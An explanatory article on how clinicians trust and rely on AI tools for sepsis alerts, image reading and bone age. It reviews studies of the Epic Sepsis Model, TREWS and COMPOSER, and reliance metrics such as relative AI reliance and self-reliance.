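# Clinicians' trust in AI tools for sepsis, radiology and bone age

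## What does it mean to trust an AI tool the right amount?

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to estimate a patient's risk of a disease, point out suspicious areas on medical images and take measurements that doctors once took by eye. Most of these tools are statistical models trained on large numbers of past cases. A clinician (a doctor, nurse or other person who treats patients) usually still makes the decision, and may act on the tool's output, set it aside or redo the whole analysis by hand. Researchers who study clinicians' trust examine why they choose one of these options and whether the choice fits the tool's accuracy. The question takes different forms for sepsis alerts, image reading and bone age.

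Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Its early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes. Sepsis alert software recalculates a patient's risk score at short intervals, using the vital signs, laboratory results and other entries that staff add to the electronic record. It sends a warning when the score passes a set threshold. A bedside nurse often sees the warning first, though some hospitals send it to a doctor or a remote monitoring team. A doctor then decides whether to order blood cultures or start antibiotics and fluids. The warning arrives unrequested, while staff are doing other work. Other sepsis tools recommend drug and fluid doses for patients already under treatment.

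An image tool analyses an X-ray, CT scan or mammogram and marks suspicious areas, scores the likelihood of disease, or does both. The radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading images, sees this output beside the image, from the start or after a first look, and decides what goes into the written report. The doctor who ordered the scan usually works from that report and may never see the AI mark.

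Bone age is a child's skeletal maturity in years. Doctors order the test when a child grows unusually slowly or enters puberty early, and they compare the result with the child's real age. The Greulich-Pyle method uses an atlas, first published by William Greulich and Idell Pyle in 1950, of reference X-rays of the left hand and wrist. The X-rays are arranged by age, in separate series for boys and girls. The reader checks which small wrist bones have appeared, the shape of the ends of the finger bones, and how far the growth plates (the cartilage where bones lengthen) have closed. The reader then finds the closest reference image, and the age beside it is the bone age. The reference children came mostly from well-off white families in Cleveland, Ohio, in the 1930s and early 1940s, so a child's bone age is relative to that group. An AI tool takes the same kind of X-ray and returns an age.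 A radiologist, or in some clinics a specialist in children's hormones, accepts or changes the number, and the treating doctor decides what to do.

### How researchers score a tool

Researchers measure the accuracy of a tool or a human reader against a reference standard, which is the answer they treat as correct. For a suspected cancer, this can be a biopsy result. For sepsis, it is usually a set of criteria that researchers apply to the patient's record afterwards, and different criteria identify different patients. Bone age has no independent measurement to check against, so researchers commonly average the readings of several experts. A bone-age tool that is scored as wrong may therefore only disagree with how those experts usually read images.

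Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of the tool's alarms that are true. Unlike the other two measures, it applies directly to a clinician who has an alarm but does not yet know whether the patient has the disease. It can be low for a rare disease even when sensitivity and specificity are high. For bone age, which is a number, researchers use the mean absolute difference, the average size of the gap between the estimates and the reference standard. If one estimate is six months too high and another is four months too low, the mean absolute difference is five months, even though the errors nearly cancel.

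### Trust, reliance and agreement

Trust is a clinician's belief that a tool's output is dependable enough to act on. Reliance is how far the output actually changes or settles the clinician's decision. The distinction comes largely from research on pilots, ship crews and factory operators. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. In Lee and See's account, experience of a machine produces beliefs about it, those beliefs shape trust, and trust contributes to an intention to use the machine, which the person may or may not act on.

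Trust is an attitude, and other factors also affect whether someone acts on it. Lee and See mention workload, the operator's self-confidence and lack of time. A nurse who believes a sepsis alert may still leave it for twenty minutes because another patient is bleeding, while a junior doctor may follow the same alert despite doubting it because hospital protocol requires it.

Agreement with an AI tool is different from both reliance and accuracy. Suppose a radiologist spots a lung nodule, then opens the AI result and finds the same nodule marked. The radiologist would have written the same report without the tool, so agreement with it is no evidence of reliance. If a later test finds that the "nodule" was a scar, the radiologist and the tool were both wrong even though they agreed.

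Surveys measure only clinicians' attitudes toward AI. In *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making*, 82.1% of 201 physicians in Saudi Arabia said they trusted AI recommendations, while 63.7% believed that AI would always need human oversight. These opinions are compatible, but they don't show what the physicians would do with a given recommendation for a given patient. Stated trust also depends on which patient the question describes. Among the 57 respondents in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 75% expressed trust in AI for stable ward patients and 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care. A single question about "trust in AI" would not show this difference.

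Studies that measured attitude and behaviour in the same people have found links ranging from moderate to undetectable. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' own ratings of how far they relied on the AI explained about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed doses for patients in written scenarios. Neither the doctors' general attitude to AI nor their ratings of how useful they had found the AI's explanations was significantly associated with how close their doses came to the AI's. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) found that dermatologists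 who were more inclined to trust technology reported more trust in the tool and relied on it slightly more.

Clinicians can also trust bad advice less and still follow it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 68 clinicians, 59 of them nurses, 21 short written cases each. Every case came with an AI diagnosis and recommendation, and 11 of the 21 were deliberately wrong. Before learning which were wrong, participants rated the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point trust scale. They still accepted half of them (374 of 748). They failed to accept 112 of 680 right ones, including 26 cases in which time ran out. This was a small pilot with invented patients and an AI that was wrong more often than right, so the percentages are a poor guide to real wards.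 But a researcher who had collected only the trust ratings would have concluded that these clinicians could handle bad advice.

Studies in this field report changes in attitude more often than changes in behaviour. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 57 studies, of which 28 reported a rise in trust, confidence or willingness to adopt a tool, and 11 reported a favourable change in observed behaviour. Some of the other 46 may not have recorded behaviour, so the lower count does not mean that it stayed the same in those studies.

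### Trust that matches the tool

Lee and See explain the right amount of trust with a graph that plots a person's trust in a machine against the machine's capability. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where the two match. Overtrust, above the diagonal, can lead people to use a machine where they should not. Lee and See's example is the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a faulty navigation system carry the ship off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Distrust, below the diagonal, can lead people to reject a machine that would have helped, and here their example is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives medical examples of both problems. Prescribers override drug-safety warnings because so many are irrelevant, and operators relied too heavily on the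 Therac-25, a radiation-treatment machine whose software failures caused severe harm.

Besides a match on average between trust and capability, Lee and See ask for resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates levels of capability. A doctor who trusts a tool that is right 70 times in 100 about as much as one that is right 95 times has poor resolution. Functional specificity means trusting each part of a system according to what it can do. A radiologist might trust a chest X-ray tool on collapsed lungs but doubt it on rib fractures. Temporal specificity means that trust adjusts over time and as circumstances change, for instance after the hospital replaces its scanner.

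A clinician's trust in an AI tool is calibrated when it rises and falls with the tool's actual accuracy for the case and setting at hand. Knowing that the tool is right nine times in ten helps, but the clinician still has to work out which results to question.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence, or to stop looking because of it. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026), a conceptual paper, limits the term to advice that appears on the screen. It proposes a separate name, "AI omission trust", for the habit of being reassured when a tool flags nothing. In its thought experiment, a chest X-ray tool has 95% sensitivity for lung nodules, so it misses five of every hundred. Radiologists examine every flagged area carefully but look less closely at the unflagged images, which contain the five missed nodules. Similarly, a low sepsis score could lead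 staff to recheck vital signs less often. Karraz and Shahin have not tested this. If they are right, incident reports would undercount the harm, because the record would show a radiologist's oversight and no AI error.

Under-reliance means discounting or ignoring advice that would have improved a decision. One cause is alert fatigue, in which clinicians respond less to alerts after seeing many false or unhelpful ones. Under-reliance is hard to spot in hospital data because clinicians dismiss true and false alerts with the same click.

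### Two rates of appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers need to know what the clinician thought before the AI answer appeared. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask each person for an answer, show the AI's answer, and ask again. They leave out every case in which person and AI agreed at the start, since an answer that was never in dispute gives no sign of who relied on whom. Two kinds of disagreement remain, with one rate for each:

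- Relative AI reliance = cases in which the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance = cases in which the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person held firm ÷ all cases in which the person was right and the AI was wrong.

A perfect reader would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. A reader who never opens the AI result scores 0% on the first and 100% on the second, and a reader who always copies the AI scores the reverse, so neither score means much without the other.

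A hypothetical radiologist, reader A, judges 100 images for a single finding that is either present or absent. Reader A and the AI initially agree on 70 images, and both are right on 65 of these and wrong on 5. On another 20 images, reader A is wrong and the AI is right. Reader A switches to the AI's answer on 12 of them, a relative AI reliance of 60%. On the remaining 10, reader A is right and the AI is wrong. Reader A keeps the original answer on 7 of them, a relative self-reliance of 70%. Two colleagues, B and C, give the same first answers as reader A but handle the 30 disagreements differently.

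| Reader | Switches to right advice | Holds firm against wrong advice | Final agreement with the AI | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 of 20 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 85 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| B | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 85 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| C | 15 of 20 (75%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 85 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

All three end up agreeing with the AI on 85 images. B gets 75 right without help but only 70 with it, while C gets 90 right with help. An audit that reported only the 85% agreement rate would give all three the same score.

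The example also shows that whether reliance counts as appropriate depends on the standard researchers choose. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Reader A improves from 75 to 84 correct readings in a hundred but doesn't meet that standard, because the AI alone gets 85. That seems harsh in a hospital where the tool may not be used unsupervised and nine more correct readings would be welcome.

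The measured rate of over-reliance also depends on how it is defined. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found 10 that used an older count, which includes cases where the person's first answer matched the AI's. On that count, reader A over-relies in 8 of the AI's 15 errors (53%), because the five images that both misread are added to the three on which A switched to the AI's answer. Schemmer's count excludes those five, so the rate is 3 of 10 (30%). Eight of the 22 experiments also reported the simple rate of agreement with the AI. Twenty of the 22 used lay participants, so the results may not apply to doctors.

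In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, lay participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The 100 who received advice without explanations switched to the advice 29.6% of the time when it was right and kept their own answer 71.9% of the time when it was wrong. Küper and colleagues ran the same kind of test in 2023 with 223 dermatologists, who classified images of skin lesions as benign or malignant. The dermatologists switched to the advice in 139 of 1,384 cases (10.0%) when it was right and kept their own answer in 487 of 569 (85.6%) when it was wrong.

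The lay participants gave way to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost exactly as often as they accepted right advice. The dermatologists gave way to wrong advice 14.4% of the time, somewhat more often than they accepted right advice. (Reader A's corresponding figures are 30% and 60%.) Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% of cases in which lay participants held firm against wrong advice as a sign that people could recognise it, but a general reluctance to change one's answer would explain the figure just as well. The dermatologists' case is less clear-cut, because on another comparison Küper and colleagues found slightly stronger reliance on correct advice than on incorrect advice. Either way, the benefit to the dermatologists was small. They made 139 corrections and 82 new errors, a net gain of 57 over roughly 5,350 readings, which fits the average improvement of one percentage point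 that Küper and colleagues report.

All this assumes that people can sometimes tell when the AI is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues point out that some errors follow a pattern that a person can learn, while others are random. If every error were random, the best policy would be to always follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the AI. Judging case by case helps only when something in the image, the patient or the tool's past behaviour indicates that the AI is wrong.

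The two rates work best for marks on images. A bone age estimate is rarely just right or wrong, so researchers can measure how far the AI shifts a reader's estimate. A reader who first estimates 10 years, sees an AI estimate of 11 and settles on 10.5 has moved halfway, and comparing both of the reader's estimates with the reference standard shows whether the move helped. Researchers can seldom calculate either measure for sepsis alerts in daily use, because records show what staff did after an alert but not what they would have done without it.

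### When a clinician repeats the analysis by hand

Clinicians sometimes repeat an AI analysis by hand because they distrust the tool. Whether repeating it makes sense depends mostly on whether it gives them new evidence.

An independent reading can expose an AI tool's errors. Reader A's first answers conflicted with the AI on 30 images, which included 10 of the AI's 15 errors. Those 10 came to light because the reader and the tool made mistakes on partly different images. If A had checked the AI's answers with its marks already in view, the reading would have been less independent and might have exposed fewer errors. New evidence can also come from outside the tool's input, such as an old scan on which the nodule was already the same size, or a nurse's observation that the patient's pulse is up because he has just climbed the stairs. Radiologists at one hospital built checks of this sort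 around one AI tool and disregarded two others. Opacity makes such checks harder, because a clinician who can't see why a tool gave a particular result has no reasoning to examine.

Checking an AI tool's result can be a waste of time. Suppose a bone-age tool gives 10 years 6 months, and the radiologist checks the same X-ray against the atlas and gets 10 years 3 months. If the child's treatment would be the same on either figure, the check has changed nothing. It is also wasted if the tool has proved more accurate on such X-rays and the radiologist would defer to it anyway.

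Checking an AI tool's results becomes distrust when the clinician repeats every analysis, whatever the tool's record, and keeps the manual answer whenever the two differ. The AI result then cannot change any decision, and this is under-reliance if the tool would have corrected some errors. The same routine can be reasonable in the first months with a new tool. A department that compares a few hundred manual readings with the AI's and follows up the disagreements learns how accurate the tool is on its own patients, and it can hardly calibrate its trust without knowing that. If nobody is recording the comparisons two years later, the routine no longer teaches the department anything. An observer who only sees a radiologist reopen the bone age atlas cannot tell whether this is distrust or a useful check without asking what the radiologist looked at first and what result would have changed the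 report.

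## Why do clinicians act on some sepsis alerts and dismiss others?

Whether a clinician was right to dismiss a sepsis alert depends on how often the tool's alerts are correct and whether this one contained information the clinician didn't already have. Sepsis tools vary widely in both respects, and hospitals deliver the alerts in different ways.

### From the record to the alert

Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic record software to hospitals, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. It is a penalised logistic regression, a fairly simple kind of statistical model. The software multiplies each entry it uses from the record by a fixed weight and adds up the products. A standard formula turns the total into a risk between 0 and 1:

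risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is an entry in the record, each w is its weight, and w₀ is a constant. Epic chose the weights by fitting the formula to past patients. The "penalty" keeps the weights small so the formula does not fit the quirks of those patients. Staff see a score from 0 to 100, which the software recalculates every 15 or 20 minutes.

Each hospital chooses the score at which the software sends an alert. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose 6 (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). A lower threshold catches more septic patients but sets off more false alarms. A single score that reaches the threshold is enough to trigger an alert, so a patient scored every 15 minutes for a week has more than 600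 chances to trigger one.

The hospital also decides how soon an alert can repeat, and repeats can make up many of the alerts clinicians receive. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports that an automated sepsis alert in a University of Michigan children's intensive care unit fired 895 times for 406 patients in three months, and that 486 of those alerts were repeats.

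### Why sepsis is hard to score

No single test shows that a patient has sepsis, so researchers use sets of criteria. The most widely used set, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected infection and new organ damage. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, counted an infection as suspected when staff had ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and, around the same time, given at least two doses of antibiotics. For organ damage, they required a rise of at least two points on the SOFA score, which grades how badly the organs are failing.

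This definition depends partly on what doctors did. It excludes septic patients who never received antibiotics, and it can include patients with other illnesses if their doctors ordered cultures and gave antibiotics as a precaution.

The time of onset is just as uncertain. Researchers usually measure how early software predicts sepsis from the moment when the patient's record first meets the definition, but doctors often act before then. Kamran and colleagues examined 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (which helps to show whether tissues are short of oxygen) before the patient met the criteria.

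A study would count an alert that fires in that interval as early, even though it comes late for clinicians on the ward. The doctor's order may even have triggered the alert, since the first Epic model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. To see how much this mattered, Kamran and colleagues evaluated the model three times, each time discarding more of the late predictions. Their main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

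| Predictions counted | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these hospitalisations, so a positive predictive value of 5% is about what a nurse would get by picking patients at random. The restriction may be somewhat too strict, because a lactate order can be routine, without anyone suspecting sepsis, and discarding the later predictions leaves the model with less data on each patient. Still, many of the model's apparent successes were warnings about patients staff were already investigating or treating.

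### What 1,000 patients look like to the Epic model

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) described their study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, as the first independent test of the Epic model. They reviewed 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these hospitalisations. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At the hospital's threshold of 6, its sensitivity was 33% and its specificity was 83%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

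For 1,000 hospitalisations, those rates work out as follows:

- 2,552 ÷ 38,455 is 6.6%, so 66 patients have sepsis and 934 do not.
- The model flags 33% of the 66, which gives 22 true alarms and 44 missed cases.
- It leaves 83% of the 934 unflagged and flags the other 17%, which gives 159 false alarms.
- Of the 181 alarms, 22 are true, a positive predictive value of 12%.

A patient's estimated chance of sepsis is 6.6% before any alarm, 12% after an alarm, and a little over 5% if no alarm sounds. A doctor who has just examined the patient would rarely change the patient's care because of either shift.

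Not all of the 22 true alarms per 1,000 hospitalisations would have helped, either. Wong, Otles and colleagues found that the model flagged 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics, which is about 5 per 1,000 hospitalisations, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

Epic replied that Michigan's threshold of 6 was low. The company said it would suit a rapid response team, which checks on deteriorating patients throughout the hospital and may want alerts on more patients, but that attending doctors and nurses would need a higher one. Epic also said the analysis left out the tuning a hospital should do before it turns on the alerts. But 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher threshold would have reduced the sensitivity below 33%.

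Epic makes a better argument in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, where it points to the same 183 patients and says that the model would probably have identified people whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers and Epic agree on the number but disagree about whether it justifies the other alarms. They also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objects that it relied on billing codes alone.

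The result at Michigan did not hold everywhere. Published AUROCs for the first version range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Clinicians at different hospitals could therefore hold opposite opinions of the same product and both be right.

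### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on about 227,000 encounters at four US health systems, using scores it produced during live use. They set the threshold at each site so the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The table converts their rates into approximate numbers per 1,000 encounters, with the 2021 result at the top.

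| Model and site | Patients with sepsis | True alarms | False alarms | Reported positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan (2021 study) | 66 | 22 | 160 | 12% |
| Version 2, Michigan | 41 | 25 | 160 | 13% |
| Version 2, Oregon Health & Science University | 64 | 38 | 110 | 26% |
| Version 2, Emory | 35 | 21 | 60 | 25% |
| Version 2, MetroHealth | 18 | 11 | 40 | 20% |

The top row uses a different definition of sepsis, so it is only a rough comparison. When Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients at the same sensitivity, the old one had a positive predictive value of 7% to 14% and the new one 13% to 26%. The new version is also better at identifying sepsis before doctors start testing or treating for it. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or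 a culture, and its correct warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order. Because the alerts were live, some may have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that the definition counts, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. The researchers checked for a rise in recorded sepsis after the switch and found none.

Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one if the hospital counts every alert and checks whether sepsis followed within 12 hours. In the first hour, the new model also needs a blood count to give a reliable score. At Michigan, 30% of the encounters with sepsis were left out of the analysis for this reason. According to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations still used the old model in August 2025, while 95 had the new one.

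False alarms on this scale can lead to alert fatigue. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, Michigan Medicine switched off its Epic alerts because nurses complained that there were too many. The wards had filled with very sick COVID-19 patients, and the model had been trained on other patients. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of Epic alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary that attributes this as much to fatigue and workload as to the model. A nurse may still have gone to the bedside after an unacknowledged alert, so staff did not necessarily ignore the other 87%.

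### How clinicians came to trust TREWS

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University built a sepsis tool called TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), and five Johns Hopkins hospitals adopted it. When an alert fires, the doctor can open a page in the patient's record that lists the measurements behind it, with a star beside the most important ones. The doctor then confirms that the patient has sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until more information arrives.

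Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 doctors and 7 nurses at one of these hospitals, a 285-bed community hospital, in 2018 and 2019. All preferred TREWS to the hospital's previous alert, a fixed rule that kept firing for patients whose diagnosis was already clear. Few could explain how TREWS worked, and some wrongly believed that it also checked each measurement against a fixed limit, but this did not put them off. They said knowing the reasoning behind a particular alert would not change their decision, and they had little time to study the starred measurements.

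Clinicians trusted the sepsis tool because they had watched how it behaved with different kinds of patients over several months, and because colleagues or department heads had recommended it. Some had also seen how the developers tested it. Being able to ask the development team questions and request changes added to their trust.

One of those changes helps explain why they acted on the alerts. After early feedback from clinicians, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ damage before it fired, so a doctor who went to the bedside would find something to confirm or rule out. The wait also reduced the warning time that makes prediction attractive. An alert before any symptom could be the most valuable kind, but the doctor has nothing to check it against and may well decide it is false. When Henry and colleagues asked what would persuade clinicians to act before symptoms appeared,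 some wanted evidence from clinical trials. Others said they would need to see a patient develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert.

The interviewees had all used TREWS for at least six months and had agreed to talk to the research group that built it, so the sample probably leans towards people who liked it. The usage records are less open to this bias. Over two years the five hospitals screened 469,419 encounters, and TREWS raised an alert in 31,591 of them (6.7%), including 82% of the encounters with sepsis. Clinicians entered a judgement on 89% of the alerts, 73% within three hours. For other alert systems, Henry and colleagues cite response rates of 6% to 45%. The response rate measures attention more than agreement, since clinicians confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the patients they assessed.

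The Johns Hopkins team also found that clinicians were more likely to give a judgement on a septic patient's alert within three hours if they worked in the emergency department or had recently dealt with another TREWS alert. They were less likely to do so when there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours. This last finding is some of the more direct evidence for alert fatigue, because it comes from one tool in the same hospitals rather than from comparing a good product with a bad one.

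Accuracy alone could explain much of the difference in how clinicians responded to TREWS and the Epic model. About one in four TREWS alerts was for a patient with sepsis, compared with one in eight for the first Epic model at Michigan, and TREWS found 82% of sepsis cases while the Epic model found 33%. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls clinicians' role in designing TREWS a major factor, but notes that the two tools also differ in their training data, what they try to predict and the support hospitals gave them.

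### Does a confirmed alert save lives?

Septic patients fared better when a clinician promptly confirmed the TREWS alert. Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS*, studied 6,877 septic patients whom the tool flagged before they had received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the median time from alert to antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter than when nobody did, after adjustment for differences between the groups. Adjusted hospital mortality was also 3.3 percentage points lower, and patients had less organ failure and shorter stays.

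In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) find these data compelling but point out that the study was not randomised. This matters because clinicians chose which alerts to confirm. Imagine 100 septic patients who all set off an alert. Seventy have fever, low blood pressure and an obvious source of infection. Their doctors recognise sepsis at the bedside, start antibiotics and click "confirm", and 7 of the 70 die. The other 30 have no fever and several other illnesses. Their doctors suspect something else, dismiss the alert and give antibiotics hours later, and 6 of the 30 die. Mortality is 10% among patients whose alerts were confirmed and 20% among those whose alerts were dismissed. Now suppose the doctors would have done exactly the same with the software switched off. The same 13 patients would have died, so the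 alert had no effect, even though comparing the two groups makes it appear to halve mortality.

Clinicians using TREWS were more likely to dismiss a septic patient's alert when key symptoms were absent or when the patient was severely ill in other ways. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how sick the patients were and how they presented, which removes part of the bias. They could not adjust for the doctor's skill or for what the doctor noticed at the bedside but didn't record. Some of the bias runs the other way, since clinicians also dismissed more alerts on younger patients, who are generally less likely to die of sepsis. It is not known how much of the 3.3-point difference would remain in a fair comparison.

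For that, a hospital has to let chance decide which patients' doctors receive the alerts, and then compare everyone in the two groups, whatever the doctors clicked. A few small trials have done so:

- Boussina and colleagues describe a trial with 142 patients in which a machine-learning alert reduced deaths and shortened stays.
- They also mention a randomised project at one centre in which patients whose care included the first Epic model spent more days alive and out of hospital over the following 28 days.
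- In Thailand, a trial at a single centre assigned groups of patients to an alert or to usual care. According to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, 68% of septic patients in the alert group and about 60% in the other received antibiotics within an hour of arrival.

By three hours the gap in the Thai trial had narrowed from 8.3 percentage points to 5.5, so for some patients the alert only sped up a treatment they would soon have received anyway. The Epic result is more surprising because that model did so badly at Michigan. Part of the explanation may be that its accuracy varied between hospitals. A mediocre alert can also help if it reaches someone with time to act on it. Such trials remain rare, and only three of the 11 studies in the 2025 review reported what happened to care or patients after the alerts went live.

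### Nurses and doctors

Nurses and doctors often disagree about how useful an alert is. *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System Designed to Predict Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (Ginestra et al., 2019) surveyed staff at a Philadelphia teaching hospital within six hours of each alert. Among nurses, 42% found the alert helpful and 30% said it had changed the patient's care, compared with 16% and 9% of doctors and other prescribers.

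The prescribers were more likely than the nurses to think that the patient had sepsis at the time of the alert (40% compared with 13%). A correct alert didn't help a doctor who already suspected sepsis, but it could give a nurse a reason to call the doctor. The survey covered 362 alerts, but only half of the nurses and 30% of the prescribers replied, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

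Some hospitals have a nurse relay sepsis alerts so that doctors can ask questions, which they can't do with a pop-up. Duke University Hospital created a nursing role to watch the scores from Sepsis Watch, its tool for monitoring emergency department patients, and speak to the doctors. The workload was small enough for this. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that during a six-month pilot, about 14 patients a day met the criteria for sepsis and 7 were at high risk. In interviews for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, staff discussed the tool's accuracy, the value of human communication, and difficulties in passing information from one person to the next.

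The University of California San Diego sent alerts from COMPOSER, a deep-learning model that learned patterns from past records, to bedside nurses in two emergency departments. Unusually, when a patient's data look too unlike the cases it learned from, the model labels the case "indeterminate" and raises no alarm. Together, the nurses received about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. They closed only about 6% without responding, and in more than half of the cases they chose "will notify MD immediately".

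Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before COMPOSER was introduced with 1,152 from the 145 days after. Hospital mortality was 10.3% before and 9.5% after, a fall of 0.8 points. The researchers attribute a larger reduction of 1.9 points, or 22 lives, to the tool, because a statistical model of the earlier trend predicted mortality of 11.4% without it. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore depends on the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The improvement in mortality was significant at only one of the two hospitals, although both gave more patients the full set of recommended sepsis treatments.

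Patients received antibiotics sooner when the nurse chose to notify the doctor. For an 80-year-old man with typical scores, the researchers' model estimates 7.7 hours from arrival to antibiotics if the nurse notifies the doctor and 14.5 hours if the nurse answers "no infection suspected". As with TREWS, the difference may partly reflect which patients were chosen, because nurses presumably call the doctor about those who look most septic. Boussina and colleagues also did not measure how the alerts affected patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics they did not need.

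In a deployment described in 2025, the UC San Diego system uses a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) when COMPOSER's score falls in an uncertain middle range. The model assesses whether the patient is likely to have sepsis or a condition that resembles it, such as heart failure or a blood clot in the lung. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* lists 19 conditions that the model considers. The model does part of the sorting that nurses and doctors otherwise do after an alert.

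### Which dismissals were reasonable?

At Michigan in 2018 and 2019, 88% of flagged patients did not have sepsis, so a doctor who looked at a flagged patient, saw no sign of infection and closed the alert was usually right. Dismissing an alert was also sensible when the patient was already on antibiotics. Hospital data would show this as a dismissed true alert, but the dismissal did not harm the patient.

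Dismissing the alerts without checking the patient is harder to defend. If a check takes five minutes, the 38 checks needed to find one septic patient who hasn't received timely antibiotics take a little over three hours. That is a lot of interrupted work for a nurse with a full ward, who may get several alerts about the same patient. It could be worthwhile for a rapid response team, which is roughly what Epic argued. The case for checking is stronger with the second version, at least at the sites where one in four or five flagged patients had sepsis.

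The TREWS records make it possible to estimate how well clinicians sorted true alerts from false ones. They assessed alerts on 28,243 patients, of whom about 7,600 had sepsis by the researchers' later definition. Clinicians confirmed 71% of the alerts on septic patients and about 25% of the rest. Of the roughly 17,600 patients whose alert they did not confirm, about 13% had sepsis. Their judgement was clearly better than chance, and seven times out of eight they were right not to confirm. (The figures probably flatter them a little: a doctor who confirms sepsis goes on to order cultures and antibiotics, and definitions of sepsis tend to count those orders.)

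That 13% still comes to more than 2,200 patients. The Johns Hopkins team looked more closely at 2,463 septic patients who were assessed promptly and later needed a substantial course of antibiotics, usually four days or more. Clinicians had dismissed the alert for 712 of them, or 29%. Some of those patients may not yet have been septic when they were assessed, because doctors using TREWS assess only the patient's present state. For many of the others, the tool had probably detected something that the doctor had not.

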